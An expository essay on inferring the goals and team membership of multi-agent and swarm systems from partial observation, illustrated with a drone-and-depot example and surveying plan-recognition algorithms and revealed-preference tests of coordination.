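# Inferring the Goals of Distributed and Swarm Systems from Partial Observation

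## What an observer of a group is trying to find out

Goal recognition is the task of inferring from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. Psychologists and artificial-intelligence researchers posed a version of the problem in the 1970s to test theories of how people understand each other's actions. Rieffer-Champlin (2023), in *Team Plan Recognition*, traces this history and notes that most methods still deal with a single agent. In many cases where recognition would be useful, several agents act at once, and an observer outside the group sees only part of what they do.

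Suppose an air-defence officer is watching ten small drones cross a valley with two supply depots, A and B, on the far side. Hills sometimes hide some of the drones. She cannot read their radio traffic, and a few of them may belong to somebody else, such as a surveyor. She has to work out where the drones are heading, as she would with a single drone, but also which of them are acting together. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026), which lists drone attacks among its applications, treats this as one problem in which the observer must infer the teams and each team's goal together. But the observer first has to settle what "the goal of the group" means, since it can mean at least four things.

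### Four meanings of a group's goal

Sometimes a group's goals are just the separate goals of its members. Each trader in a grain market wants to buy low or sell high, and an observer who knows what every trader wants may have nothing more to learn about what "the market" wants. Members' goals can conflict, as the traders' do. Albrecht and Stone (2018) point out in their survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, that the same action can suggest different things depending on whether goals are common or conflicting. A drone that cuts in front of another may be shielding it or blocking it.

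A team goal is an outcome that several agents act together to bring about. Suppose the drones can overwhelm the defences of depot A only if they all arrive within the same ten seconds. No drone can do this alone, and each one's flight makes sense only in light of the others'. A drone that arrives early, for example, circles and waits for the rest. *MR-TGN* (Brammanayagam and Muniraj, 2026) trains a neural network to predict the intent of air-combat teams. It likewise argues that a snapshot or a short stretch of flight often doesn't reveal a team's intent, because the intent shows only in how the aircraft coordinate over time.

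The officer may care more about a third thing, the goal of whoever designed or directs the group. The drones might be a swarm, a large group of similar agents that each act on local information and need no central controller at run time. Each drone might only follow its neighbours and fly towards a radio signal, with nothing on board that represents a depot, while the person who launched them wants depot A destroyed. That goal lies outside the group the officer is watching. She can infer it from the drones' behaviour only if she assumes that they work as their operator intended, and a programming error could send them to B. Markets have designers too, and the company that runs the grain exchange wants fees from a high volume of trade, a goal that none of the traders share.

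Finally there are outcomes that a group produces and nobody aims at. Termites build mounds with chambers and chimneys, yet each worker responds to cues close at hand, such as the scent of freshly laid soil, and none has a plan of the mound. A biologist may say that the mound ventilates the nest, and natural selection may explain why termites build that way, but this is a claim about function, which is a different matter from an aim. The day's grain price has the same character: it comes out of everybody's trading and is no trader's purpose. The mistake of reading it as a purpose has consequences. Someone who thinks the market "wanted" a higher price will expect the traders to push the price back up after a fall, and they may do nothing of the kind. (Termites do repair a breached mound, which is a good part of why mounds tempt people to posit an architect.)

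Some philosophers think a group itself can have a goal, and they often start from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system, which excludes a volcano because physics predicts it better. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a related account of group agency. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) describes an agent as having states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List argues that firms and nation states qualify because social scientists cannot make sense of what they do without treating them as agents, and we may provisionally accept as real whatever our best explanations require. Pedestrians sharing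 a street don't qualify. Workers on strike don't either, even though they act jointly and may share intentions, so a team can have a goal without being a group agent. Others doubt the group-level account. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) contrasts it with one drawn from the anthropologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. An observer can use Dennett's test without settling this dispute, and suppose that ten drones together want depot A if that predicts their moves better than ten separate suppositions do.

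### Goals, plans, roles, tactics and rules

A goal is the intended result of behaviour, and a plan is the series of steps by which an agent means to reach it. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, give an example from computer security. A hacker who wants to steal data scans the system for weaknesses, breaks in, acquires administrator privileges, copies the data and deletes the logs. The scan alone fits theft, vandalism and mere information-gathering equally well. *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (2013) notes that one action usually serves several possible goals, and that sequences of actions tend to narrow them down. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) treats goal recognition as part of the wider task of plan recognition. An observer may identify only the goal or only the plan. The officer may be sure of the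 target and have no idea of the route, or recognise the route up the valley while both depots remain possible.

A group's plan divides into roles, the parts that individual agents play. Brammanayagam and Muniraj mention information providers, coordinators, decision-makers and task executors, and stress that roles are usually hidden and may change during a mission. An observer can easily mistake a role for a goal. For example, a decoy flies towards B to draw attention away from A, its team's actual goal.

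A tactic is a pattern of action suited to the circumstances, such as approaching low behind a ridge or splitting up to draw fire, and is smaller than a plan. Because the same tactic can serve many goals, recognising it may help an observer predict the next minute of a group's behaviour without revealing much about its goal. An interaction rule describes how one agent responds to its neighbours, without reference to any goal. An example is "Turn away from any neighbour closer than five metres; otherwise match the average heading." Such rules can produce flight that looks purposeful, so they are an alternative to goals as an explanation of the same record.

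### What the observer does not see

A group's joint trajectory is the complete record of every agent's states and actions over time. An observer almost never has this record and must work from a partial observation, which can fall short in several ways at once.

| What the observer lacks | In the valley |
|---|---|
| Some agents | Two drones fly behind a ridge the whole way |
| Some times | Cloud blocks the camera for a minute |
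| Accurate readings (noise) | A drone that turns left appears to fly straight |
| Messages | The drones exchange encrypted signals |
| Membership | Some of the ten belong to a surveyor |
| The number of agents | Two drones close together give a single radar echo |

An observer can fill some of these gaps more easily than others. Geib and Goldman show that the structure of a plan often fills in missing times. If a log shows somebody gaining administrator privileges with no earlier break-in, the break-in must have happened unseen. Observers can also use the effects of actions, which are often harder to hide than the actions themselves. For example, a state might build a nuclear device in secret but would find it hard to hide a test. In Geib and Goldman's worked example, the observer sees only a break-in and, later, deleted logs, and allows for at most three unseen actions. Nine sequences of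 events fit. The method reconstructs two missing steps with confidence, but finds theft and vandalism equally likely as the hacker's goal. It also depends on a library of plans that contains the hacker's real one.

Noise is usually handled with a table that gives the probability of each possible report for each action the agent might have taken. Sometimes the observer doesn't see actions at all. Albrecht and Stone give the example of robot football, where a player has to infer a pass from changes in the ball's position and speed. They also raise the subtler problem that agents act on private observations. A drone that swerves may have detected something that the officer has not.

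An observer who can't see a team's messages seems to lose more information than one might expect. Rieffer-Champlin describes a recogniser, built by Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe in 2002, that tracks a team's progress through its plan from communications alone. The same review compares seven methods for recognising team plans. Two need a complete record, and only one can run while the team is still acting. The officer in the valley needs a method that tolerates gaps and gives an answer before the drones arrive.

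### Indifferent, helpful and hostile groups

How the observer should interpret a gap depends on why it is there, and so on the group's attitude to her. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) credits Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981) with distinguishing two settings. In keyhole recognition, the observer watches an agent go about its business. In intended recognition, the agent cooperates by acting so that the observer will understand it, as when a pilot rocks the wings to acknowledge a signal. Some authors distinguish the two by whether the agent knows about the observer, but an agent can know about her and not care. It therefore seems best to class all indifferent agents under keyhole recognition, whether or not they know about the observer. According to Albrecht and Stone, the great majority of methods assume keyhole recognition.

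In adversarial recognition, the agent knows about the observer and tries to defeat the inference. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* calls this obstructed recognition. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka use "adversarial" differently in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, where an adversary is an agent whose goals oppose the observer's. By that definition, a man who abandons a suitcase in a crowded station is an adversary even if he is unaware of the camera and does nothing to mislead whoever is watching. Here the term always refers to an agent that tries to defeat recognition.

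Hostility of that kind changes the inference. Geib and Goldman insert the unseen actions that a plan requires, but they do not model why the agent chose to hide one step rather than another. In *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition*, Lisý, Píbil and colleagues object that earlier work on adversaries treated missing observations as accidents, and they model recognition as a game between two rational players. In one of their examples, an actor has three plans, X, Y and Z, worth 9, 9 and 7 to it, and the observations give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Ordinary recognition gives Z, and so does weighting each probability by the plan's worth, which yields 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5. But a strictly rational actor would never choose a plan worth 7 when it could have 9, so Lisý and colleagues rule out Z and answer Y, the likelier of the remaining two. The method is elegant but rather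 fragile, because if Z is worth 10 to the actor, the same reasoning yields Z with certainty, and observers seldom know an enemy's valuations that well.

A group can be in more than one setting at once, because the setting is a relation between the group and a particular observer. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) describes an agent that uses the same course of action to make its goal clear to a friendly observer and obscure to a hostile one.

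### Describing the group as a game

Much of the theory describes a group as a Markov game. At each step the world is in some state *s*, for example the positions of all ten drones. Each of the *n* agents chooses an action, and the state and the actions together fix the probability of every possible next state:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ)

"Markov" here means that earlier history matters only through the present state. Each agent *i* also has a reward function, rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which scores states and actions by how well they serve that agent's goal. A drone's reward function might give 10 for reaching depot A and subtract 1 for every minute of battery life used. When all the agents have the same reward function, they have a common goal in the strictest sense. The observer sees some of the states and actions and tries to infer the reward functions from them.

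To predict behaviour from rewards, the theory needs an assumption about how agents choose when the results depend on each other's choices. A common assumption is that they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Two drones that meet head-on in a narrow gorge are in equilibrium if both keep right or if both keep left, so an observer who sees them keep right cannot tell from this whether either prefers that side.

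### Ten drones, two depots and one move

A much simpler model is enough for weighing evidence. Suppose all ten drones are flying to the same depot, either A or B. They dodge trees, gusts and one another, so each observed move goes towards the true destination with probability 0.6 and towards the other depot with probability 0.4. The officer starts with no reason to favour either depot, and gives each a probability of 0.5.

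Bayes' rule says how she should revise these figures. She multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, then rescales so that the results sum to one. After one move towards A:

P(A | move towards A) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

Her conclusion depends on what she believed before the move. If an informant had already persuaded her that B was the target with probability 0.8, the same move would raise the probability of A only from 0.2 to about 0.27.

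It is often easier to work with the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. A move towards A contributes ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, in favour of A, and a move towards B contributes the same amount against. The KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio gained per observation when the first of the two hypotheses is true:

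D(A‖B) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081

This is a fifth of what a single favourable move contributes, because even when A is the destination, four moves in ten point the other way and cancel most of the gain. The number of moves the officer needs depends largely on this figure.

Log-likelihood ratios from different drones add up if the drones' moves are independent given the destination. Albrecht and Stone note that many methods assume this independence so that they can model each agent separately. Drones in tight formation do not move independently. If nine of them copy a leader, ten moves towards A provide little more evidence than one, and an officer who adds all ten ratios will be far too confident.

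The list of hypotheses can mislead her too. Albrecht and Stone note in their summary of methods that assign probabilities to a fixed set of hypotheses that these methods cannot detect whether the set itself is wrong. Suppose the drones are surveying the valley, have no interest in either depot, and are equally likely to move towards A or B. The officer's two probabilities will still sum to one. Over a long watch, the chance surplus of moves in one direction will tend to grow, and eventually it will push the probability for one of the depots close to one.

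## Working out which agents form a team and what each team wants

A recogniser for groups takes in a record of what the agents did, a set of possible teams, and a list of goals that each team might have. A hypothesis puts every agent in a team and gives each team a goal. The recogniser scores each hypothesis by how well it accounts for the record, then returns a ranking or, if it also has prior probabilities, a probability for each hypothesis. Methods differ in where the scores come from and in how they cope with the number of hypotheses, which grows very quickly. If each of ten drones may be acting alone or with any of the others, and each team wants either depot A or depot B, the officer has 4,412,798 hypotheses to consider. (Two separate teams that both want A count as a different hypothesis from one larger team that wants A, because only teammates coordinate.)

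### Comparing the costs of plans

For a single agent, the scores can come from a planner, a program that finds the cheapest sequence of actions leading to a goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, run the planner twice for each candidate goal. One run finds the cheapest plan that fits the observed actions, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. If the observed actions lie on a cheap route to the goal, they are evidence for it, and if they would be a detour, they are evidence against it. With O for the observations, G for the goal, c for cost and β for how strongly the agent prefers cheaper plans, the probability of the observations is:

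P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β[c(G, with O) − c(G, without O)]))

Suppose the officer glimpses one drone crossing a saddle between two hills. Flying to A takes 10 minutes over the saddle and 12 by the best other route. Flying to B takes 14 minutes over the saddle and 11 by the best other route. With β = 1, the drone would cross the saddle with probability 0.88 if it wants A and 0.05 if it wants B. If the officer started from even odds, she should believe with probability 0.95 that it wants A.

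The observer saw only one moment of the flight, and the planner computed the rest. The method therefore suits records with gaps, as long as the planner has an accurate model of the terrain and the drone. Ramírez and Geffner also assume that actions have predictable effects and that both agent and observer know the full initial state. An earlier version of their method kept only the goals for which the observed actions lay on an optimal plan, so a single wasted step could eliminate the true goal. With the newer formula, a wasted step only lowers that goal's probability.

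A planner can also work out what a team would do, as in Argenta and Doyle's *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* (2016). They tested it on Blocksworld, a standard problem in which agents stack blocks into towers, and needed two pruning strategies to limit the number of hypotheses. With the more aggressive one, the recogniser computed an average of 1.05 plans per goal at each time step, compared with 0.56 for a single agent. Rieffer-Champlin explains that in a later version, the likelihood of a division into teams is inversely proportional to the total cost of the teams' plans. The recogniser updates these likelihoods while the agents are still acting, and uses a priority queue to avoid recomputing all of them after each observation.

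### Matching the record to a library of team plans

An observer who already knows how such groups operate can look for familiar patterns instead of using a planner. Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010), in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, write the record as a table with a row for each time step and a column for each agent. Each team plan in their library is a smaller table. A plan occurs in the record if it exactly matches some consecutive rows and some choice of columns, with the columns taken in any order. The observer then looks for the set of occurrences that covers every cell of the record exactly once and has the highest total value. Teams can change over time. In one example, agents 1 and 2 work as a pair for one step, then agent 4 joins them for a three-agent plan, while agent 3 works alone throughout.

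Banerjee and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method finds answers quickly in every large case. Their proof starts from exact cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete, in which the task is to choose sets from a given collection so that every element appears in exactly one chosen set. They turn each element into an agent with a distinct string of actions, and each set into a team plan made up of its members' strings. Explaining the record then amounts to finding an exact cover, so a fast recogniser would also solve exact cover quickly.

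The difficulty comes from the number of agents. Recognizing a single agent's plan is NP-complete with a compact, hierarchical library, but takes polynomial time if the library lists every possible plan in full, though that library may be exponentially larger. *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2015) shows that with many agents, even when every plan is listed, the problem takes polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed, but is still NP-complete if the number can grow. This holds even when the record covers a single time step.

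Team size also affects how hard the problem is. The 2010 proof still holds when every plan involves exactly three agents, but *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2011) gives a polynomial-time method for unchanging teams of at most two. If membership can change, the problem is NP-complete even when the agents' social network is a simple chain.

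These results describe how difficulty grows in the worst case, so they don't rule out solving the problem for ten drones. In 2010, Banerjee and colleagues ran 2,400 random problems, each with 20 agents and 100 time steps, and found that they could often discard large parts of the search early. A bigger practical weakness is that the method requires an exact match. An unseen action leaves a blank entry in the table, and misreading even one action can rule out the true explanation.

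Rieffer-Champlin describes a method, published by Zhuo in 2019, that works even when actions are missing from both the record and the library, and when the account of what each action does is incomplete. Zhuo expresses the problem as a long list of logical conditions. For example, one condition might be that a drone can drop a load only if it is carrying one. With so much information missing, there may be no explanation that satisfies every condition, so the program looks for one that satisfies as many as possible, though that explanation may be wrong.

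In 2018, Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith used planners instead and assumed that the observer sees only changes in the world. Their recognisers can discard an observation that no action by the team explains, which would help the officer if a surveyor's drone strayed into view. Explanations rank higher if they discard fewer observations and add fewer unseen actions. But the planners ran out of time more often as the number of agents and possible actions grew. The officer may therefore have to choose between a fast library that needs a clean record and a planner that can handle gaps but only for a small group.

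### Following a team through its messages

An observer who already knows a team's plan may need little more than the team's messages to work out what its members are doing. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes OVERSEER, a system built to follow a team of 11 to 20 software agents, including helicopter pilots and a route planner, through a simulated evacuation. Regular status reports from 11 agents would have taken about 50,000 messages in fifteen minutes. OVERSEER instead had to infer what every agent was doing at any moment from the roughly 100 messages the agents sent one another in their ordinary work.

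When OVERSEER treated the agents separately, it was right less than 4% of the time. Kaminka and colleagues improved it by assuming coherence, meaning that teammates carry out the same team plan together, so a message from one pilot is evidence about all of them. Coherence also leaves far fewer hypotheses to consider, because their number grows in proportion to the size of the plan instead of exponentially with the number of agents.

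OVERSEER also used earlier runs to predict when the team would send messages, so it could treat a missing message as evidence. If the agents normally announce the end of a step and have not done so, they are probably still working on it. With these predictions and estimates of how long each step lasts, OVERSEER averaged 84% accuracy over ten runs, with a range of 72% to 97%. Hiding a random tenth of the messages reduced its accuracy by less than 8% in two of the three runs tested, and by slightly more than 10% in the other.

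Five people new to the task received the same messages, the plan, and unlimited time. They averaged no more than 70% on any run. Kaminka himself served as the human expert and did about as well as OVERSEER, but he already knew the test runs.

OVERSEER was also run by the people who set up the team, so they had the right plan and could assume that the messages were truthful. In two runs with an unusual number of crashes and other failures, the predictions about messages helped much less, because OVERSEER had learned them from successful runs. OVERSEER can detect some disagreements within a team, but because it relies on coherence, it cannot represent a team whose members are following different plans. With an unfamiliar group, the observer may need to know whether the members are following the same plan.

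### Inferring teams from how agents plan

Inverse planning starts with a model of how agents with given aims would act, and reasons backwards from their actions to their aims. In a group, the model must also include how each agent accounts for the others. A Nash equilibrium is a poor model of agents who give up reward to help one another, so *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) uses a few simple operations instead. In best response, an agent plans for itself and treats the others' behaviour as fixed. In joint planning, each member works out how a single controller would direct the team to maximise the team's total reward, and then carries out its own part of that plan. The model can nest these operations. If agent A expects B and C to plan jointly against it, for example, it can choose its best response to their plan.

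Each structure of this kind gives every action a value, Q, in the current state. In the model, an action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ), where a higher β again means a more consistent preference for better actions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each structure given the observed actions. Structures can be nested without limit, so Shum and colleagues consider only the simplest ones in their experiments and treat them as equally likely at the start.

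The model was tested on a grid-based hunting game with three hunters. A hare is worth 1 point to the hunter who catches it. A stag is worth 20 points, to be shared, but catching it requires at least two hunters to step onto its square at the same moment. Thirty-seven people watched nine short scenes and rated how likely it was that each pair of hunters was cooperating. One move was often enough to show who was working with whom. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another towards a stag, then turned back for a hare. After that, the people's ratings and the model's estimates no longer indicated that the two were a team.

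In *Theory of Minds*, the model's probabilities correlated at 0.90 with people's average ratings. Using only the best-fitting structure, instead of averaging over all of them, reduced this to 0.86. When people predicted the hunters' next moves, the correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.38 for a model in which agents anticipate one another but never plan jointly. This is good evidence that people use some notion of joint planning when they watch a group.

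It is weaker evidence that the model can identify real teams, because the experiments compared its answers with human judgements, not with known teams. In one scene, people inferred cooperation sooner than the model did, and the model matched them better with a stronger prior for cooperation, but this doesn't show that the people were right. Hunters also had to converge on a stag to catch it, so a crude rule that groups agents who move closer together might have done well. Shum and colleagues propose further tests in which convergence would not reveal the team. They also say that the computation scales poorly with the number of agents, and that an observer of a large group may have to ignore individual minds.

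### Four drones in two pairs

Suppose the officer knows that four drones are flying in two pairs and that each pair's goal is either A or B. There are three ways to pair the drones and four ways to assign the pairs goals, which makes twelve hypotheses. She sees drones 1 and 2 fly towards A and drone 4 fly towards B, while drone 3 circles. Drones 1, 2 and 3 are level with each other, and drone 4 is some way behind them.

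A drone normally flies towards its own depot with probability 0.6, flies towards the other with probability 0.3, and circles with probability 0.1. If it is ahead of its partner it tends to wait, and these figures become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities of two drones' moves gives a score for each possible pair and goal:

| Pair | If the pair wants A | If the pair wants B |
|---|---|---|
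| 1 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

If drones 1 and 2 want A and drones 3 and 4 want B, the observed moves have a probability of 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.108. If drones 1 and 3 want A and drones 2 and 4 want B, the probability is 0.06 × 0.12 = 0.0072, fifteen times smaller. A factor of five comes from drone 3, whose circling makes sense if it is waiting for drone 4. If all twelve hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the officer should now assign a probability of 0.84 to drones 1 and 2 being a team but only 0.45 to her best complete hypothesis, so she has learned more about the teams than about their goals.

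### Searching seven million hypotheses

Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi apply this arithmetic on a much larger scale in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition*. Their recogniser, MAGR-BB, gets its probabilities from a neural network trained in a simulator to choose good actions for any agent, given the state of the world, the agent's team and the team's goal. To score a hypothesis, MAGR-BB gives the network the recorded states with the hypothetical team and goal, then reads off the probability of the action the agent actually took.

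The network also receives the latest actions of some of the agent's supposed teammates, in a fixed order, so a drone that merely copies a teammate adds little evidence.

MAGR-BB adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. For a division P of the agents into K teams, T₁ to T_K, with goals g₁ to g_K, the score S is the sum of the separate teams' scores:

S(P, g₁, …, g_K) = S(T₁, g₁) + … + S(T_K, g_K)

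The test problem was a version of Blocksworld with four agents in two pairs. Each pair had its own workspace with seven blocks and a goal of stacking two, three or four of them in a given order, which allows 1,092 goals. The workspaces distinguish the pairs, so there are six ways to assign the agents. This gives 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 complete hypotheses at every step, but only 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 scores for a team and a goal. Each complete hypothesis can be evaluated by adding a few of these scores.

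MAGR-BB then uses upper bounds to avoid most of the additions. The sum of the teams' best scores is the highest total that any hypothesis with those teams can reach. In the drone example, this bound is ln 0.0072, or −4.93, for the pairing of 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and the bound for the remaining pairing is no higher. All four hypotheses that pair 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 score at least −4.31, so an officer who wanted only the four best hypotheses could drop the other eight without constructing them.

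New observations can only lower a score, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. Old bounds therefore still hold, so MAGR-BB can sometimes discard a whole division into teams without updating its scores. For the remaining divisions, it sorts each team's goals by score and combines them from the best down, stopping when no further combination can enter the top ten.

MAGR-BB found the same top hypothesis as an exhaustive search at every step, and the same final top ten. At the last step, it constructed 10 complete hypotheses instead of 7,154,784. Yet it ran only 2.91 times as fast when up to a tenth of the steps contained random actions, and 2.43 times as fast when a fifth did. The exhaustive search used the same table of team scores, so the work MAGR-BB avoided was mostly simple addition. Most of the gain in speed came from making fewer score updates, about half as many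 at low noise and 39% fewer at the highest noise level.

MAGR-BB identified the right teams and goals by the end of every episode, but it was tested on only five recorded episodes at each noise level. Without noise, it took an average of 1.6 steps to identify the teams and 6.4 to identify both goals, in episodes that lasted only 7 steps. The separate workspaces probably made the teams easier to identify, since picking up a block reveals which workspace an agent belongs to. The observer also had a complete record of every state and action, and Thomas and colleagues leave partial observation and shared resources to future work. It is also unclear how well the network would score agents that act differently from how it learned to act in training. If it assigns their actions a low probability even under the true hypothesis, its ranking of the hypotheses is of very little use.

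Adding the scores is valid only if the teams are what Thomas and colleagues call non-competitive, meaning that a team's score does not depend on another team's goal. Teams may still react to each other's positions, because positions are part of the recorded state. But suppose drones 3 and 4 are interceptors trying to protect whichever depot drones 1 and 2 are targeting. The probability that drone 3 turns towards A then depends on the goal of drones 1 and 2, so a single score for drones 3 and 4 is not enough. The officer could add the scores anyway and risk a wrong ranking. Otherwise she needs a score for every combination of the two pairs' goals. With 1,092 goals per pair, that is about 1.2 million scores for each way of dividing the drones.

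## Testing whether the agents act together

A recogniser that compares hypotheses needs a list of goals or plans to choose from. An observer without such a list can still test whether the group's behaviour could be a joint effort towards some goal. Economists developed a test for this in households, and engineers have since applied it to networks of radars and groups of drones. The observer treats the behaviour as a series of choices made on a limited budget and looks for choices that contradict one another.

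### Consistency in a single decision maker

Suppose a shopper buys basket X on a day when basket Y would have cost less. If she always prefers more food to less, she must like X better, since she could have bought Y and had money left for something extra. If on another day she buys Y when X is cheaper, no stable preference explains both purchases. Economists call this approach revealed preference. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference also rules out longer cycles, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

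The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the observer needs to check nothing else. Write pₜ for the prices on occasion t and xₜ for the basket the shopper bought. The record obeys the axiom exactly when there are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that for every pair of occasions s and t:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

Here uₜ is the shopper's utility, a score for how much she likes the basket, and λₜ is the utility of one more unit of money on that occasion. The term pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is the extra money that xₛ would have cost at occasion t's prices. The utility of xₛ can therefore exceed that of the basket she bought by at most what that extra money was worth to her. If the numbers exist, some utility function makes every purchase the best she could afford. Finding them is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

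### Totals from a group

Suppose a household buys two goods. At prices (1, 2) it takes the quantities (1, 2), and at prices (2, 1) it takes (2, 1). Each bundle cost 5 when the household chose it, and the other bundle would have cost 4. Afriat's inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Together they require λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, but λ₁ and λ₂ must both be positive, so no single utility function fits the household's choices.

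But the household may contain two people, Ann and Ben, with different tastes. In 1988 Pierre-André Chiappori proposed treating a household's purchases as the outcome of bargaining between its members. The economist doesn't need to know how they bargain, only that the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change within the budget could make one member better off without making another worse off. In this section, coordination means Pareto efficiency in this sense. In *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior* (2007), Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen describe the household as maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities within its budget. A member's weight represents bargaining power and can change from one occasion to the next.

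With this much freedom, the purchases are easy to explain by supposing that Ann took everything on the first occasion and Ben took everything on the second. Ann got (1, 2) when she could have had less, and later had no money to spend, so her choices never conflict, and neither do Ben's.

Totals alone rarely refute coordination, because the observer has to rule out every way of dividing them. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, point out that a single observation can never refute it, since one can always put all the weight on one agent and find a utility that fits. When the observer sees only totals, the same is true of any record with no more observations than members, because a different member could have taken everything on each occasion, as Ann and Ben did. A record of the combined choices of ten drones therefore needs at least eleven observations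 to refute coordination.

A group can fail the test with only one more observation than it has members. Suppose Ann and Ben's household buys one of three items on each of three occasions, never the same one twice, and each time the item it buys costs 3 while the other two cost 1 each. Whoever takes at least half of the item spends at least 1.5, when their share of either other item would have cost at most 1. With two people and three occasions, one of them must have taken at least half on two occasions, and those two choices contradict each other. The same construction works for ten drones with eleven items and a price of 11 for the chosen one. Records like these are presumably uncommon.

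People in real households also share goods, such as a car or a heated room. *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) gives separate conditions for this more general case, using only prices and total quantities. It also derives the minimum number of goods and observations needed to refute the model.

Seeing part of what each member took makes the test stricter. If the observer knew that Ann and Ben had each taken half of both bundles in the original example, each would have spent 2.5 when the other half-bundle cost 2, which would rule out coordination. Cherchye and colleagues call these observed amounts assignable quantities and treat them as lower limits on each member's share. The observer then looks for a division of the rest that lets every member pass Afriat's test. This search is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only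 be 0 or 1, and it is usually harder to solve than a linear program.

The observer also has to know the prices. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) cites Bachmann's result that Pareto efficiency is essentially untestable when the observer sees only what people had and what they consumed. This is because, if everybody has the same linear utility, no redistribution can help one person without hurting another, so every allocation is efficient.

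Even when prices are available, real data can pass the test by a wide margin. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) tests couples' purchases against a model of efficient bargaining in which each partner discounts the future at a constant rate. After allowing for measurement error, the test statistic was 0.018, and the model would be rejected only above 9.49. The couples may bargain efficiently, but the test may also be lenient.

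### Radars and drones as consumers

A radar network's limited power plays the role of a household's budget, and the best way to use that power depends on what the target does. In *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022) use this to apply the household test from the target's side. The target varies its manoeuvres and records how the radars respond. In later work on drones, the radar is the observer instead.

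| | Household | Radar network | Drone group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Prices in the shop | The target's manoeuvres | The radar's signal |
| Choice | Goods for each member | Each radar's signal power | Each drone's manoeuvres |
| Budget | Income | Total power | A limit on how precisely the radar tracks the group |

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, write αₜ for the radar's signal at time t and βₜⁱ for the manoeuvre of drone i. Both are lists of numbers, one for each component of the motion that the radar tracks. The drones want to achieve their own flight objectives while staying partly hidden, so they face a joint limit:

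αₜ · (βₜ¹ + … + βₜᴹ) ≤ 1

If the radar measures one component more precisely, manoeuvring in that component uses more of the limit, as a dearer good uses more of a household's income. The group passes the test if, for every drone i and every pair of times s and t, there are numbers u and positive numbers λ that satisfy:

uₛⁱ − uₜⁱ − λₜⁱ αₜ · (βₛⁱ − βₜⁱ) ≤ 0

This is Afriat's condition again, once for each drone.

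The test's connection to real tracking is less well supported than its algebra. Snow and Krishnamurthy claim that stronger manoeuvres let the radar track a drone more precisely, and that manoeuvring therefore counts towards the limit. But in their tracking model, stronger manoeuvres add randomness to the drone's path, which normally makes tracking less precise. Before using the test, an officer would have to establish that the drones face a limit of this form.

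A second difficulty is that the weights can change over time in the 2022 paper, as in the household model, but are written as constant in the later papers. With constant weights, the group would act like a single decision maker, and its totals would have to pass Afriat's test for one person. Ann and Ben's totals fail that test, even though each of them passes separately. The inequalities therefore test the looser hypothesis, in which priority can shift between agents over time.

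### Recovering each agent's utility

If the numbers u and λ exist, they also give a utility function for each agent:

Uⁱ(β) = the smallest value, over all times t, of uₜⁱ + λₜⁱ αₜ · (β − βₜⁱ)

Each observation sets an upper limit on the utility of any other choice, and the function takes the lowest of these limits. For Ann, one such function is the smaller of 1 + 0.8x + 1.6y and 1 + 2x + y, where x and y are her quantities of the two goods. The function x + 2y fits her choices equally well. But at equal prices, she would buy twice as much of y as of x under the first function and only y under the second. A longer record with more varied prices would rule out some utility functions, but more than one would still fit.

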